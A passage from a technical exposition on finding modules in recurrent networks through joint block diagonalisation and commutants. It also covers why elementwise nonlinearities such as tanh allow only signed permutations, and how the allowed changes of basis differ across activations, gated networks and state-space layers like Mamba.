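The two matrices commute, so $A_2$ belongs to the commutant. It has the eigenvalue 1 once and the eigenvalue 0 twice. For the eigenvalue 1, the generalised eigenspace is the line through $(0,1,1)$. For the eigenvalue 0, it is the plane spanned by $(0,0,1)$ and $(-\tfrac12,1,0)$. With the plane's vectors first, the change of basis gives

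$$S^{-1}A_1S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&\tfrac12&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}A_2S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The plane does not split further because each matrix has only one invariant line in it. Commuting matrices therefore cannot always be diagonalized in the same basis.

No orthogonal change of basis can split this pair. If one did, the commutant would contain a symmetric matrix that multiplies each of the perpendicular blocks by a different number. But every matrix in this commutant has the form $aI + bA_2 + cA_2^2$, which is symmetric only if $b = c = 0$, and $aI$ multiplies every block by the same number. A non-orthogonal change of basis can still separate the line from the plane. The angle between them is 18 degrees, and by Demmel's formula the best condition number for this split is $3 + \sqrt{10}$, or about 6.2. That condition number is small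 enough to cause no trouble in practice, but a program that searches only for orthogonal splits would report a single module.

### Why orthogonal splits are rare

The commutant also gives a test for orthogonal splits of a single matrix. If an orthogonal change of basis makes $W$ block-diagonal, it does the same to $W^T$. Conversely, suppose both $W$ and $W^T$ map a subspace into itself. If $x$ lies in the subspace and $y$ is perpendicular to it, then $x \cdot Wy = W^Tx \cdot y = 0$, so $W$ also maps the orthogonal complement into itself. So $W$ has an orthogonal split exactly when $W$ and $W^T$ have a joint split.

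To see that a generic matrix has none, write

$$H = \tfrac12(W + W^T), \qquad K = \tfrac12(W - W^T).$$

A matrix $X$ commutes with $W$ and $W^T$ exactly when it commutes with $H$ and $K$. Since $H$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are generically distinct. In the basis of these eigenvectors, any $X$ that commutes with $H$ is diagonal, with entries $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Commuting with $K$ then requires

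$$K_{jk}\,(x_k - x_j) = 0$$

for every $j$ and $k$. If no off-diagonal entry of $K$ is zero in this basis, all the $x_j$ are equal, so $X$ is a multiple of the identity and there is no split.

In a matrix for 100 neurons, 99 of the entries $K_{jk}$ above the diagonal must be zero to split off one perpendicular direction, and 2,500 must be zero to split the state into two perpendicular halves. In the four-neuron network used throughout, five of the six such entries are zero, and the sixth links the two directions of the oscillator. The network therefore has three perpendicular modules, which would be very unlikely in a random matrix.

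### The cost for larger networks

For $n$ neurons and $N$ matrices, the commutant method has $n^2$ unknowns and $Nn^2$ equations. Cai and Liu (2016), in *An Algebraic Approach to Non-Orthogonal General Joint Block Diagonalization*, solve a system of the same size by singular value decomposition, and the number of operations grows as $n^6$. With 100 neurons, there are 10,000 unknowns and on the order of $10^{12}$ operations, which is manageable. With 1,000 neurons, there are a million unknowns and on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. Most entries of the stacked system are zero, so methods that exploit this can use fewer operations.

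A shortcut uses the same idea as the argument about $H$ and $K$. We form a random combination $R$ of the matrices and compute its eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues of $R$ are distinct, every member of the commutant is diagonal in this basis. We then rewrite all the $A_i$ in the same basis and link two coordinates whenever some rewritten matrix has a nonzero entry connecting them. The connected groups of coordinates are the joint blocks, once we merge any groups joined by a complex pair. The running time grows only as $n^3$ for each matrix. However, if the eigenvectors of $R$ are nearly parallel, small errors in the weights can produce large entries where there should be zeros.

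### Permutations of three objects

Suppose a linear network stores three numbers and the input tells it which two to swap. The matrices that swap the first two and the last two numbers are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Repeated swaps of these two kinds produce all six permutations. A matrix that commutes with both must stay the same under any reordering of the three coordinates, so all its diagonal entries are equal and so are all its off-diagonal entries:

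$$X = \begin{pmatrix} a&b&b\\b&a&b\\b&b&a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $a + 2b$, on the line through $(1,1,1)$, and $a - b$ twice, on the plane of states whose entries sum to zero. No choice of $a$ and $b$ gives three distinct eigenvalues. The finest joint split therefore has one block of size 1 and one of size 2. In the perpendicular basis $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,0)$, $(1,1,-2)$, scaled to length one, the two matrices become

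$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&-1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first block holds the sum of the three numbers, which no swap can change, so all the information about their order is in the plane. If the network starts with the numbers −1, 0 and 1, the six possible arrangements are the corners of a regular hexagon in that plane.

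A researcher who looked at only $P$ or only $Q$ would count three modules, because each matrix is symmetric and has three perpendicular eigenvectors. But the lines that $P$ and $Q$ reverse are 60 degrees apart, so applying one swap after the other rotates the plane by 120 degrees and leaves no line in it invariant.

The plane cannot split into two lines, because both matrices would then be diagonal in one basis. Diagonal matrices commute, but $PQ$ and $QP$ turn the plane in opposite directions. Small changes to the weights don't make the split possible. The difference $PQ - QP$ has norm $\sqrt3$, and changing both matrices by at most $\varepsilon$ changes it by at most $4\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$. At least one of the matrices would therefore have to change by 37% of its norm before the two could share a full set of eigenvectors, whereas an arbitrarily small change is enough to give a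 single matrix a full set.

### What diagonal recurrences can track

The same limit applies to recurrent layers. Rochau shows that a fixed basis can diagonalise all of a layer's transitions only if each is diagonalisable and every pair commutes. This excludes typical configurations of DeltaNet and RWKV-7, two recurrent designs whose transitions change with the input. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) also cites the need for commuting matrices as evidence that diagonal transitions are restrictive. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) extends a complexity bound for diagonal transitions to transitions that are all diagonal in one fixed basis, so the change of basis does not make them more powerful.

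Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, prove that one layer with diagonal transitions cannot track permutations of three objects over sequences of arbitrary length at finite precision, even if the transitions are complex-valued and depend on the input. Two layers are enough, because the first can record whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, and the second can rotate by multiples of 120 degrees in a direction that depends on the first. In their experiments, however, models trained on sequences of up to 60 inputs did not find such a solution and failed to stay above 90% accuracy at length 100, although one design learned the task when training started close to the known solution.

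Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, got somewhat further with diagonal models. Their best diagonal model reached length 200, while a tanh network reached 1,000, the longest length they tested. They argue that having the right blocks is not enough. If a sequence of inputs returns every arrangement to itself, as two identical swaps do, a linear update that represents the arrangements exactly must preserve the differences between them. It must then also preserve any error in the direction of those differences, whereas a nonlinear update can shrink it. Linear layers with blocks larger than 1×1 can nonetheless learn permutations of three, four and five objects, according to *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026).

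### Matrices with noise

Trained matrices never share blocks exactly. After almost any small perturbation, the commutant contains only multiples of the identity, and the exact method reports one module. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8&0\\0&0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0.01\\0.01&0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix that commutes with the first matrix must be diagonal. If it also commutes with the second, the entries of 0.01 in the second force its two diagonal entries to be equal, even though the two neurons are almost independent.

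The remedy is to accept matrices that nearly commute. Cai and Liu replace the exact solutions with a near-null space, which the singular vectors of the stacked system with small singular values span. They work on a related problem from signal processing, in which a change of basis turns $A_i$ into $S^TA_iS$ instead of $S^{-1}A_iS$, but their error bound carries over. Suppose that

$$\sum_i \|A_iX - XA_i\|_F^2 \le \delta^2\,\|X\|_F^2 ,$$

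and that $S^{-1}XS$ is block-diagonal with blocks $G_1, G_2, \dots$. If $\text{sep}$ is the smallest separation between any two of these blocks, as defined in the previous section, then the entries outside the blocks of all the matrices $S^{-1}A_iS$ together have a norm of at most

$$\frac{\kappa(S)\,\delta\,\|X\|_F}{\text{sep}} .$$

In the example, the diagonal matrix $X$ with entries 1 and −1 gives $\delta = 0.02$, $\|X\|_F = \sqrt2$, $\kappa(S) = 1$ and a separation of 2. The bound is 0.014, which is exactly the norm of the two stray couplings.

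The bound depends on finding an $X$ whose eigenvalues form well-separated clusters, and $\delta$ is hard to choose. Increasing $\delta$ gives more blocks but strengthens the couplings between them. The smallest singular value of the commutant system is always zero because the identity commutes with every matrix, so the second smallest measures how close the matrices come to a joint split. In their tests, Cai and Liu set $\delta$ to 1.2 times the corresponding value. This rule always produces a candidate, even for random matrices, so a researcher should compare both the singular value and the remaining couplings with those of random matrices of the same size.

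Takanori Maehara and Kazuo Murota published an error-controlled algorithm for orthogonal splits in 2011. According to Al-Dweik and colleagues, it uses the eigenvectors of a Hermitian matrix that commutes with every matrix in the set (for real matrices, a symmetric one is enough). It therefore cannot split Al-Dweik and colleagues' 3 by 3 pair, but its change of basis never magnifies errors.

Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, prove conditions under which their method recovers the correct blocks from noisy matrices. They again use the signal-processing version, and they allow the blocks to occupy only part of the space. Their first step finds that part by stacking all the matrices and their transposes. This step finds the correct dimension if the noise in the stack is smaller than $\phi/2$, where $\phi$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the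 stack without noise. With noise of $0.1\phi$, the sine of the largest angle between the true and recovered subspaces is at most $0.1/0.9$, so the angle is at most about 6 degrees.

*Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* uses two quantities to analyze how noise affects a block structure shared by several matrices. The modulus of uniqueness measures how far the matrices are from having a second split into blocks of the same sizes. The modulus of non-divisibility indicates whether the blocks are close to splitting further. If either is small, noise can change the computed split a great deal, much as nearly equal eigenvalues make the split of a single matrix sensitive to noise.

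Many programs instead search directly for a basis that makes the couplings small, and such a search can get stuck. Akema, Yamagishi and Yamada (2020), in *Approximate Simultaneous Diagonalization of Matrices via Structured Low-Rank Approximation*, give a family of 2 by 2 pairs that one basis diagonalises exactly, but on which an established search method makes no progress at all. One such pair is

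$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0.4\\0.1&0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and twice the same matrix. Their own method first looks for a nearby set of matrices that can share a full set of eigenvectors and then diagonalises that set exactly. A failed search is thus poor evidence that a network has no shared blocks.

### Jacobians of a three-bit memory

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, studied a 100-unit GRU, a recurrent network with gates, whose task seems to require three modules. At every step, each of three input channels delivers −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the network must report the latest nonzero value on each channel.

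They trained the GRU together with a second network that predicts a nearby fixed point for any state. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when there is no input. Extra terms in the training objective kept the GRU close to its linear approximations around these points. The trained system used eight fixed points, one for each combination of the three bits. The Jacobian at each point typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, so the state held its value almost indefinitely along a few directions.

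Smith and colleagues took the nine leading left eigenvectors of the Jacobian at each of the eight points and measured how strongly each eigenvector responds to the six possible nonzero inputs, a +1 or a −1 on one of the three channels. The eigenvectors responded almost only to inputs that would flip a stored bit. When the memory holds (−1, 1, −1), for example, they respond to +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third.

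This explains how the network ignores redundant inputs, but it does not establish joint blocks. A module for the first bit would need directions that respond to the first channel alone, and the results do not tie any eigenvector to a single bit. Smith and colleagues also did not test whether the eight Jacobians share a basis. The matrix that carries inputs into the hidden state may itself suppress redundant inputs, in which case the selection would not come from the eigenvectors. This matrix also changes from one fixed point to another, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers projected its effects onto the readout instead.

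Computing the commutant would directly test whether the three memories are independent. The eight Jacobians give 80,000 equations in 10,000 unknowns, and independent memories should produce a near-solution whose eigenvalues form at least three clusters. Each channel should then drive only its own block, and the first bit's block should be the same at all four fixed points where that bit has the same value, regardless of the other two bits. Even a clear success would cover only eight states of a network that the special training had changed. An ordinary GRU learned stable fixed points for the eight memories, with unstable ones between them, and retraining it with the extra terms replaced this arrangement with the new one.

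The same study compared Jacobians in two other experiments. In one, a 128-unit network had to add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on a context signal. In both contexts a single direction with eigenvalue 1 stored the running total. The left eigenvector, which determines how much each input adds to that total, changed with the context, so that the relevant input had a strong effect and the other had almost none. A one-dimensional module shared by both contexts would have the same left eigenvector in both, so the network must use either different modules in the two contexts or a larger block that contains both directions.

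In the other experiment, Smith and colleagues fitted a model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The model's Jacobian had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every time step of every trial. The Jacobians therefore share a basis only because they are all the same matrix, and testing them jointly adds nothing to an ordinary eigenvalue split of that matrix.

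## Which changes of basis an elementwise nonlinearity allows

In a linear network, any change of basis for the hidden state preserves the behaviour, and the methods described so far depend on this. In a network that applies tanh to each neuron at every step, the only changes that give another tanh network with the same behaviour are reordering neurons and flipping their signs, and these cannot make a dense recurrent matrix block-diagonal.

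### The commutation condition

Take the classical update $h_t = \varphi(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t + b)$ and describe the state by $h' = Ah$. Multiplying by $A$ gives

$$h'_t = A\,\varphi\!\left(WA^{-1}h'_{t-1} + Ux_t + b\right).$$

The matrix $A$ now stands outside the nonlinearity. To reach a network of the original form, with $W' = AWA^{-1}$, $U' = AU$ and $b' = Ab$, we have to move $A$ inside, which requires

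$$\varphi(Az) = A\,\varphi(z) \quad \text{for every } z .$$

The change of basis that reveals the blocks of the four-neuron network fails this test. For $z = (1,0,1,0)$, the first entry of $\tanh(Az)$ is 0.888, but the first entry of $A\tanh(z)$ is 1.077, which is outside the range of tanh.

Suppose a researcher transforms $W$, $U$ and $C$ anyway and applies tanh in the new coordinates. The table shows the outputs after a pulse of size 1 into neuron 1, with neuron 1 as the readout:

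| Network | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, in either basis | 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.256 | 0.410 |
| Tanh on the four neurons | 0.762 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.272 |
| Tanh on the block coordinates | 0.861 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.301 |

The network in the last row consists of separate modules, because tanh acts on each of its coordinates independently, but it differs from the network the researcher wanted to analyse. With a pulse of 0.1, all three networks agree to within 1%, because tanh is almost linear near zero.

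### Why tanh leaves only signed permutations

Near zero, $\tanh z = z - z^3/3 + \dots$. Let $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be one row of $A$. For this row the commutation condition reads

$$\tanh\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j\Big) = \sum_j a_j \tanh z_j .$$

The first-order terms always agree. The third-order terms agree only if

$$\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j\Big)^3 = \sum_j a_j z_j^3 .$$

For every pair $j \neq k$, the left side contains the mixed term $3a_j^2a_k\,z_j^2z_k$, and the right side contains no mixed terms. So $a_j^2a_k = 0$, and the row has at most one nonzero entry. Matching the coefficients of $z_j^3$ gives $a_j^3 = a_j$, so that entry is 1 or −1. Since $A$ is invertible, the nonzero entries of different rows lie in different columns.

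This makes $A$ a signed permutation, meaning a reordering of the coordinates combined with sign flips. Every signed permutation satisfies the condition, because tanh is the same function for every neuron and $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh z$. For $n$ neurons there are $2^n n!$ signed permutations, which is 384 for four neurons and about $10^{188}$ for a hundred. This set is finite, whereas a linear network allows a continuum of changes of basis.

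Like a plain reordering, a signed permutation never creates a zero, so the four-neuron matrix stays dense in all 384 cases.

Little of this is specific to tanh. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, by Albertini and Sontag, contains a short lemma that covers every differentiable $\varphi$ that is not linear. Differentiating the condition with respect to $z_j$ and $z_k$ shows that if $a_j$ and $a_k$ are both nonzero, then $\varphi'(z_j) = \varphi'(z_k)$ for all values of $z_j$ and $z_k$. The slope of $\varphi$ would then be constant, so $\varphi$ would be linear.

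### Behaviour determines the weights

The commutation condition leaves open whether two tanh networks with unrelated weights could happen to behave identically. Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag ruled this out for almost all networks in 1992 and 1993. The discrete-time theorem of Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, applies to networks without an offset that start from the zero state. It makes four assumptions:

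- The nonlinearity is smooth and odd, meaning that $\varphi(-z) = -\varphi(z)$. At zero it has a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives, and its slope tends to zero for large inputs. Tanh qualifies, but polynomials do not.
- Every neuron receives some input, and no two rows of $U$ are equal or opposite.
- Every neuron has a nonzero weight in at least one output.
- The columns of $U, WU, W^2U, \dots$ together span the state space.

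If two such networks produce the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of neurons, and a signed permutation $A$ turns one into the other: $W' = AWA^{-1}$, $U' = AU$, $C' = CA^{-1}$. The conditions on the weights are generic. Weights that violate them are solutions of certain polynomial equations, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy the conditions with probability one.

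The proof first matches the input weights. One step after starting from rest, the output is

$$C\varphi(Ux) = \sum_i c_i\,\varphi(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th row of $U$ and $c_i$ the $i$-th column of $C$. The functions $\varphi(u_i \cdot x)$ are linearly independent when no two rows are equal or opposite. A second network can produce the same sum only if its rows match those of the first one by one, up to sign, with matching readout weights. This already determines $A$, before $W$ has had any effect.

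To compare the recurrent matrices, give each network a tiny pulse, wait, and apply an arbitrary input $x$ at the moment of readout, $k$ steps after the pulse. To first order, the pulse changes the output by an amount proportional to

$$C\,S(x)\,W^kU ,$$

where $S(x)$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes $\varphi'(u_i \cdot x)$. In a linear network all the slopes are 1, and the experimenter sees only the combined effect $CW^kU$. Here, varying $x$ changes the neurons' slopes in different ways, and this separates each neuron's contribution from the others. It follows that $W'^kU' = AW^kU$ for every $k$. Therefore

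$$W'A\,(W^kU) = W'^{k+1}U' = AW\,(W^kU),$$

and since the columns of the matrices $W^kU$ span the state space, $W'A = AW$.

The continuous-time theorem has weaker assumptions. At zero, the nonlinearity and its second derivative must be zero, and its first derivative and some higher derivative must be nonzero. The allowed changes of basis are then signed permutations if the nonlinearity is odd, and only plain permutations otherwise. Albertini and Sontag explain the idea with a single neuron without feedback. If $c\,\varphi(ux) = c'\varphi(u'x)$ for all $x$, then the first and third derivatives at zero give $cu = c'u'$ and $cu^3 = c'u'^3$, so $u' = \pm u$. A linear $\varphi$ gives only the first equation, so one can double $u$ and halve $c$ without changing the output.

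Albertini and Sontag's *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* proves a third theorem, which allows any starting state and does not require every neuron to have its own readout weight. Instead, every neuron must influence some output through a chain of nonzero weights, and $W$ and $C$ must not both send the same nonzero state to zero. Together, these two requirements are equivalent to observability, which means that for any two different starting states, some input sequence produces different outputs. Without observability, uniqueness fails because a network can behave identically from two different starting states.

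Suppose one input enters the four-neuron network with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the output reads only neuron 1. In the linear version, the fast memory never affects the output, because it is stored as opposite values of neurons 2 and 4, whose effects on neuron 1 cancel. The tanh version, however, satisfies the observability condition, since $W$ is invertible and has no zeros. After an input of 0.5 from rest, the slope of tanh is 0.42 at neuron 2 and 0.07 at neuron 4. Small opposite changes in what the two neurons receive then produce unequal changes in their activity, so the memory reaches the output one step later.

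### Networks that escape the theorem

Michaud and colleagues attributed the random appearance of trained weights to a random change of basis. This explanation cannot be exact for tanh networks because, as Albertini and Sontag point out, only finitely many settings of the weights reproduce a given behaviour, at least for generic networks of this kind.

Trained networks can still have more freedom than the theorems suggest, because the theorems require equal outputs for every possible input sequence and a task covers only some of them. For example, Dräger's copy network kept its accuracy after some of its Schur couplings were removed.

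Surplus neurons are another source of freedom. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, list ways to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer and more neurons than it needs. Groups of neurons can cancel one another's output, or several copies can share the work of a single neuron. Copies have the same effect in recurrent networks. Consider two tanh neurons that receive the same input with the same weight and start from zero, with either of the recurrent matrices

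$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{or} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two neurons always have equal activity, so both networks behave identically. But no similarity transform relates the two matrices, because the first has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0 and the second has 0.8 and 0.5. The theorem does not apply because the two rows of $U$ are equal.

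### ReLU and other activations

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, allow a slightly more general exchange, in which the matrix after the nonlinearity may differ from the one before it. The intertwiner group of $\varphi$ is the set of invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

$$\varphi(Az) = B\,\varphi(z) \quad \text{for every } z .$$

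The definition comes from work on feedforward networks, but it also applies to recurrent ones. If the new hidden state is $h' = Bh$, the new recurrent matrix is $W' = AWB^{-1}$. For tanh, comparing slopes at zero gives $B = A$, so letting $A$ and $B$ differ allows no further changes of basis.

Godfrey and colleagues prove that for any nonlinear $\varphi$ that is differentiable except at finitely many points, every $A$ in the group is a permutation combined with a rescaling of each coordinate. Only the allowed scale factors depend on the activation. The table combines their results with the tanh case and with the sine case, which Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, worked out by the same technique:

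| Activation | Allowed scale factors | Matrix $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | any invertible $A$, not only rescalings | $A$ |
| Tanh, sine | 1 and −1 | $A$ |
| Logistic sigmoid | 1 | $A$ |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any positive number | $A$ |
| Gaussian bump | 1 and −1 | $A$ without its signs |
| Power $z^d$ with $d \geq 2$ | any nonzero number | each entry of $A$ to the power $d$ |

The sigmoid row is stricter than necessary for networks with offsets. Since the sigmoid of $-z$ is one minus the sigmoid of $z$, replacing a neuron's activity $h_i$ by $1 - h_i$ amounts to a sign flip once the offsets absorb the constant. The definition excludes this replacement because it allows only linear changes of the state.

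When $B$ differs from $A$, the transformed $W$ can have different eigenvalues. If the nonlinearity is a Gaussian bump, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change its output, so a single neuron behaves the same way with a recurrent weight of 0.5 or −0.5. If $\varphi(z) = z^3$, dividing $W$ by 4, doubling $U$ and dividing $C$ by 8 leaves the network's output unchanged. Splitting $W$ by its eigenvalues would therefore be a poor guide to what such a network does.

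In a ReLU network $B = A$, so the change of basis preserves the eigenvalues but can change the angles between the eigenvectors. Rescaling each neuron $i$ by a positive factor $d_i$ multiplies each weight $W_{ij}$ by $d_i/d_j$. This rescaling greatly improved the conditioning of a split in an earlier example. It is an exact symmetry of a ReLU network, so the network's behaviour does not determine the condition number of a split. A tanh network does not allow this rescaling. Positive rescaling never turns a nonzero weight into zero, so a dense ReLU matrix also stays dense.

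ReLU has a further symmetry that the intertwiner group does not include. It comes from the identity $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$. With it, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs two networks that compute the same function although the incoming weights of all three hidden neurons have opposite signs:

$$\begin{aligned} &\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1-1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2-1) - 6 \\ ={}& \text{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 10 . \end{aligned}$$

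The same identity explains why the running maximum discussed earlier can be written in two ways, with recurrent matrices of 1 and 0 if we ignore the ReLUs. A uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks therefore needs more exceptions than the one for tanh.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested these symmetries on a small image classifier with ReLU. They transformed the input to one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after a random permutation with positive rescaling than after a random rotation. In a separate test on larger image networks, they counted how many directions in a layer matched a recognisable visual concept. Rotating the coordinates reduced this number when the layer ended in a ReLU, but not when it had no activation function there. Both results fit the theory, though neither concerns recurrent networks.

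### Gated networks

LSTMs and GRUs multiply parts of the state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. A simplified version is

$$h_t = g_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t), \qquad g_t = \text{sigmoid}(Gh_{t-1} + Vx_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A general change of basis would mix coordinates with different gates, so it cannot preserve this form even if one replaces tanh by a linear function.

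An elementwise nonlinearity allows permutations of the hidden units, provided they are applied everywhere. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that the rows and columns of a recurrent matrix must undergo the same permutation. For an LSTM, *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists everything that must be permuted together: the rows of four input matrices and four recurrent matrices, eight bias vectors, the columns of the recurrent matrices and the columns of the next layer's input matrices. This matters when averaging the weights of two trained networks. In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used permutations to align the neurons of recurrent robot controllers before averaging, and outperformed other merging methods by more than 50%.

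Sign flips survive as well, but they treat the gates differently. When a coordinate of the state changes sign, its gate has to keep its value. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) uses this rule to build LSTM and GRU layers whose output mirrors correctly when the input pose does. In the simplified network, a signed permutation $A$ therefore acts as

$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \qquad G' = |A|\,G\,A^{-1},$$

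where $|A|$ is $A$ without its signs. The second formula is not a similarity transform. In a network with one neuron, flipping the sign of the state turns a gate weight of 0.5 into −0.5 and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The eigenvalues of $G$ therefore do not describe modules, whereas the eigenvalues of $W$ at least survive every signed permutation.

### A nonlinearity that allows every rotation

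Not every nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, include radial activations in their survey, which rescale the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length:

$$\varphi(z) = f(\|z\|)\,z .$$

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ does not change lengths, so $\varphi(Qz) = f(\|z\|)\,Qz = Q\varphi(z)$. Every orthogonal change of basis, including the one that makes the four-neuron matrix block-diagonal, therefore gives an equivalent network of the same kind.

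The blocks nevertheless interact. For example, let $f(r) = \tanh(r)/r$, and let the oscillator have a length of 0.5 after the state is multiplied by $W$. If both memories are at zero, the nonlinearity reduces that length to 0.46. If the memories have a combined length of 1, the total length is 1.12 and the nonlinearity reduces the oscillator's length to 0.36. The memories affect the oscillator's amplitude but not its phase, because the common factor does not change directions. A network can thus keep its form under a change of basis that makes $W$ block-diagonal and still have no separate modules. For the modules to be independent, the nonlinearity must also act on each block separately, for instance by using each block's length instead of the total.

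### Recurrences that stay linear

State space layers such as S4 and S5 apply their nonlinearity after the readout, as in $y_t = g(Ch_t)$. A change of basis $h_t \mapsto Ah_t$ replaces $C$ with $CA^{-1}$ and leaves the argument of $g$ unchanged, so these layers allow any invertible change of basis, as a linear network does. In a stack, the basis of each layer can be changed independently.

Many newer layers multiply the state by factors that depend on the input. For a given input sequence, the update is still linear in the state. As Rochau explains, a fixed change of basis also keeps each step's matrices dependent on the same inputs as before. But the transitions become $A\,\text{diag}(g_t)\,A^{-1}$, which are generally dense. To keep gates that act on each coordinate separately, we need

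$$A\,\text{diag}(g) = \text{diag}(g')\,A, \quad \text{or} \quad a_{ij}\,g_j = g'_i\,a_{ij} .$$

If a row of the change-of-basis matrix has two nonzero entries, the corresponding gates must be equal. If the gates vary independently, the only allowed changes of basis are therefore permutations, nonzero rescalings, and combinations of the two.

The three generations of Mamba show how the allowed changes of basis depend on the gate. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), each coordinate in Mamba-1 decays at its own rate, while Mamba-2 uses one decay factor for each head, a group of coordinates that the layer processes together. Mamba-3 adds a rotation that depends on the input. Only permutations and rescalings therefore preserve the form of the Mamba-1 transition when the rates differ, whereas any invertible matrix preserves the form of a Mamba-2 head's transition.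 In Mamba-3, each rotating plane can still be rotated and rescaled as a whole. In all three, the maps that compute the write and read vectors must also be able to absorb $A$, and a nonlinearity inside those maps can prevent this.

Within a Mamba-2 head, the transition is a multiple of the identity, so every subspace is invariant and every basis splits the state completely. This large freedom in choosing a basis makes the transition less informative, and any modules have to come from how the head writes and reads its state.

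Some recent designs compute the gates from the state itself. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, study the update

$$h_t = (I + \Delta_t R)\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t \mathbf{1}\,x_t ,$$

where $R$ and $\Delta_t$ are diagonal, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and each entry of $\Delta_t$ is a sigmoid of the matching entry of $h_{t-1}$, multiplied by a weight and shifted by an offset. If the input weights were free, one could rescale a coordinate and divide its gate weight by the same factor. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses this freedom to set all the input weights to 1 and moves their scale into the readout. After that, only permutations are left.

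This design gives up the linear recurrence but makes the model more capable on some tasks. Zattra and colleagues compare the two kinds of gate on a task in which a model must store the symbol that followed a trigger and output it when the trigger returns. They prove that, with a single state variable, gates computed from the state can solve the task for any number of symbols and any sequence length. With the same single variable, gates computed only from the input already fail with three symbols and sequences of length five if the state decays at every step. Gates computed only from the input did better on another task, which required copying selected symbols.

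### What a split of W still describes

What a similarity transform shows about $W$ remains true of the matrix. The behaviour of a generic tanh network without offsets determines $W$ up to a signed permutation of the units. It therefore determines the eigenvalues of $W$, and it determines the invariant subspaces up to the same signed permutation. Since tanh has slope 1 at zero, $W$ is the Jacobian at the zero state, and its modules describe how weak activity evolves.

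At larger activity, the rewritten network needs a new nonlinearity. In the coordinates $h' = Ah$, the exact update is

$$h'_t = \psi(W'h'_{t-1} + U'x_t), \qquad \psi(z) = A\tanh(A^{-1}z) .$$

In the four-neuron network, $W'$ is block-diagonal but $\psi$ is not elementwise. Let $p$ be the first coordinate of the oscillator and $q$ the slow memory, both after multiplication by $W'$ and before the nonlinearity. They share neurons 1 and 3, so $\psi$ replaces $p$ by

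$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[\tanh\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2} + \tanh\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}\right] \approx p - \frac{p^3}{6} - \frac{p\,q^2}{2} .$$

The last term makes the oscillator depend on the memory. This dependence does not appear in $W'$, and it grows with the square of the memory's activity.

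## What stays separate when the network is nonlinear

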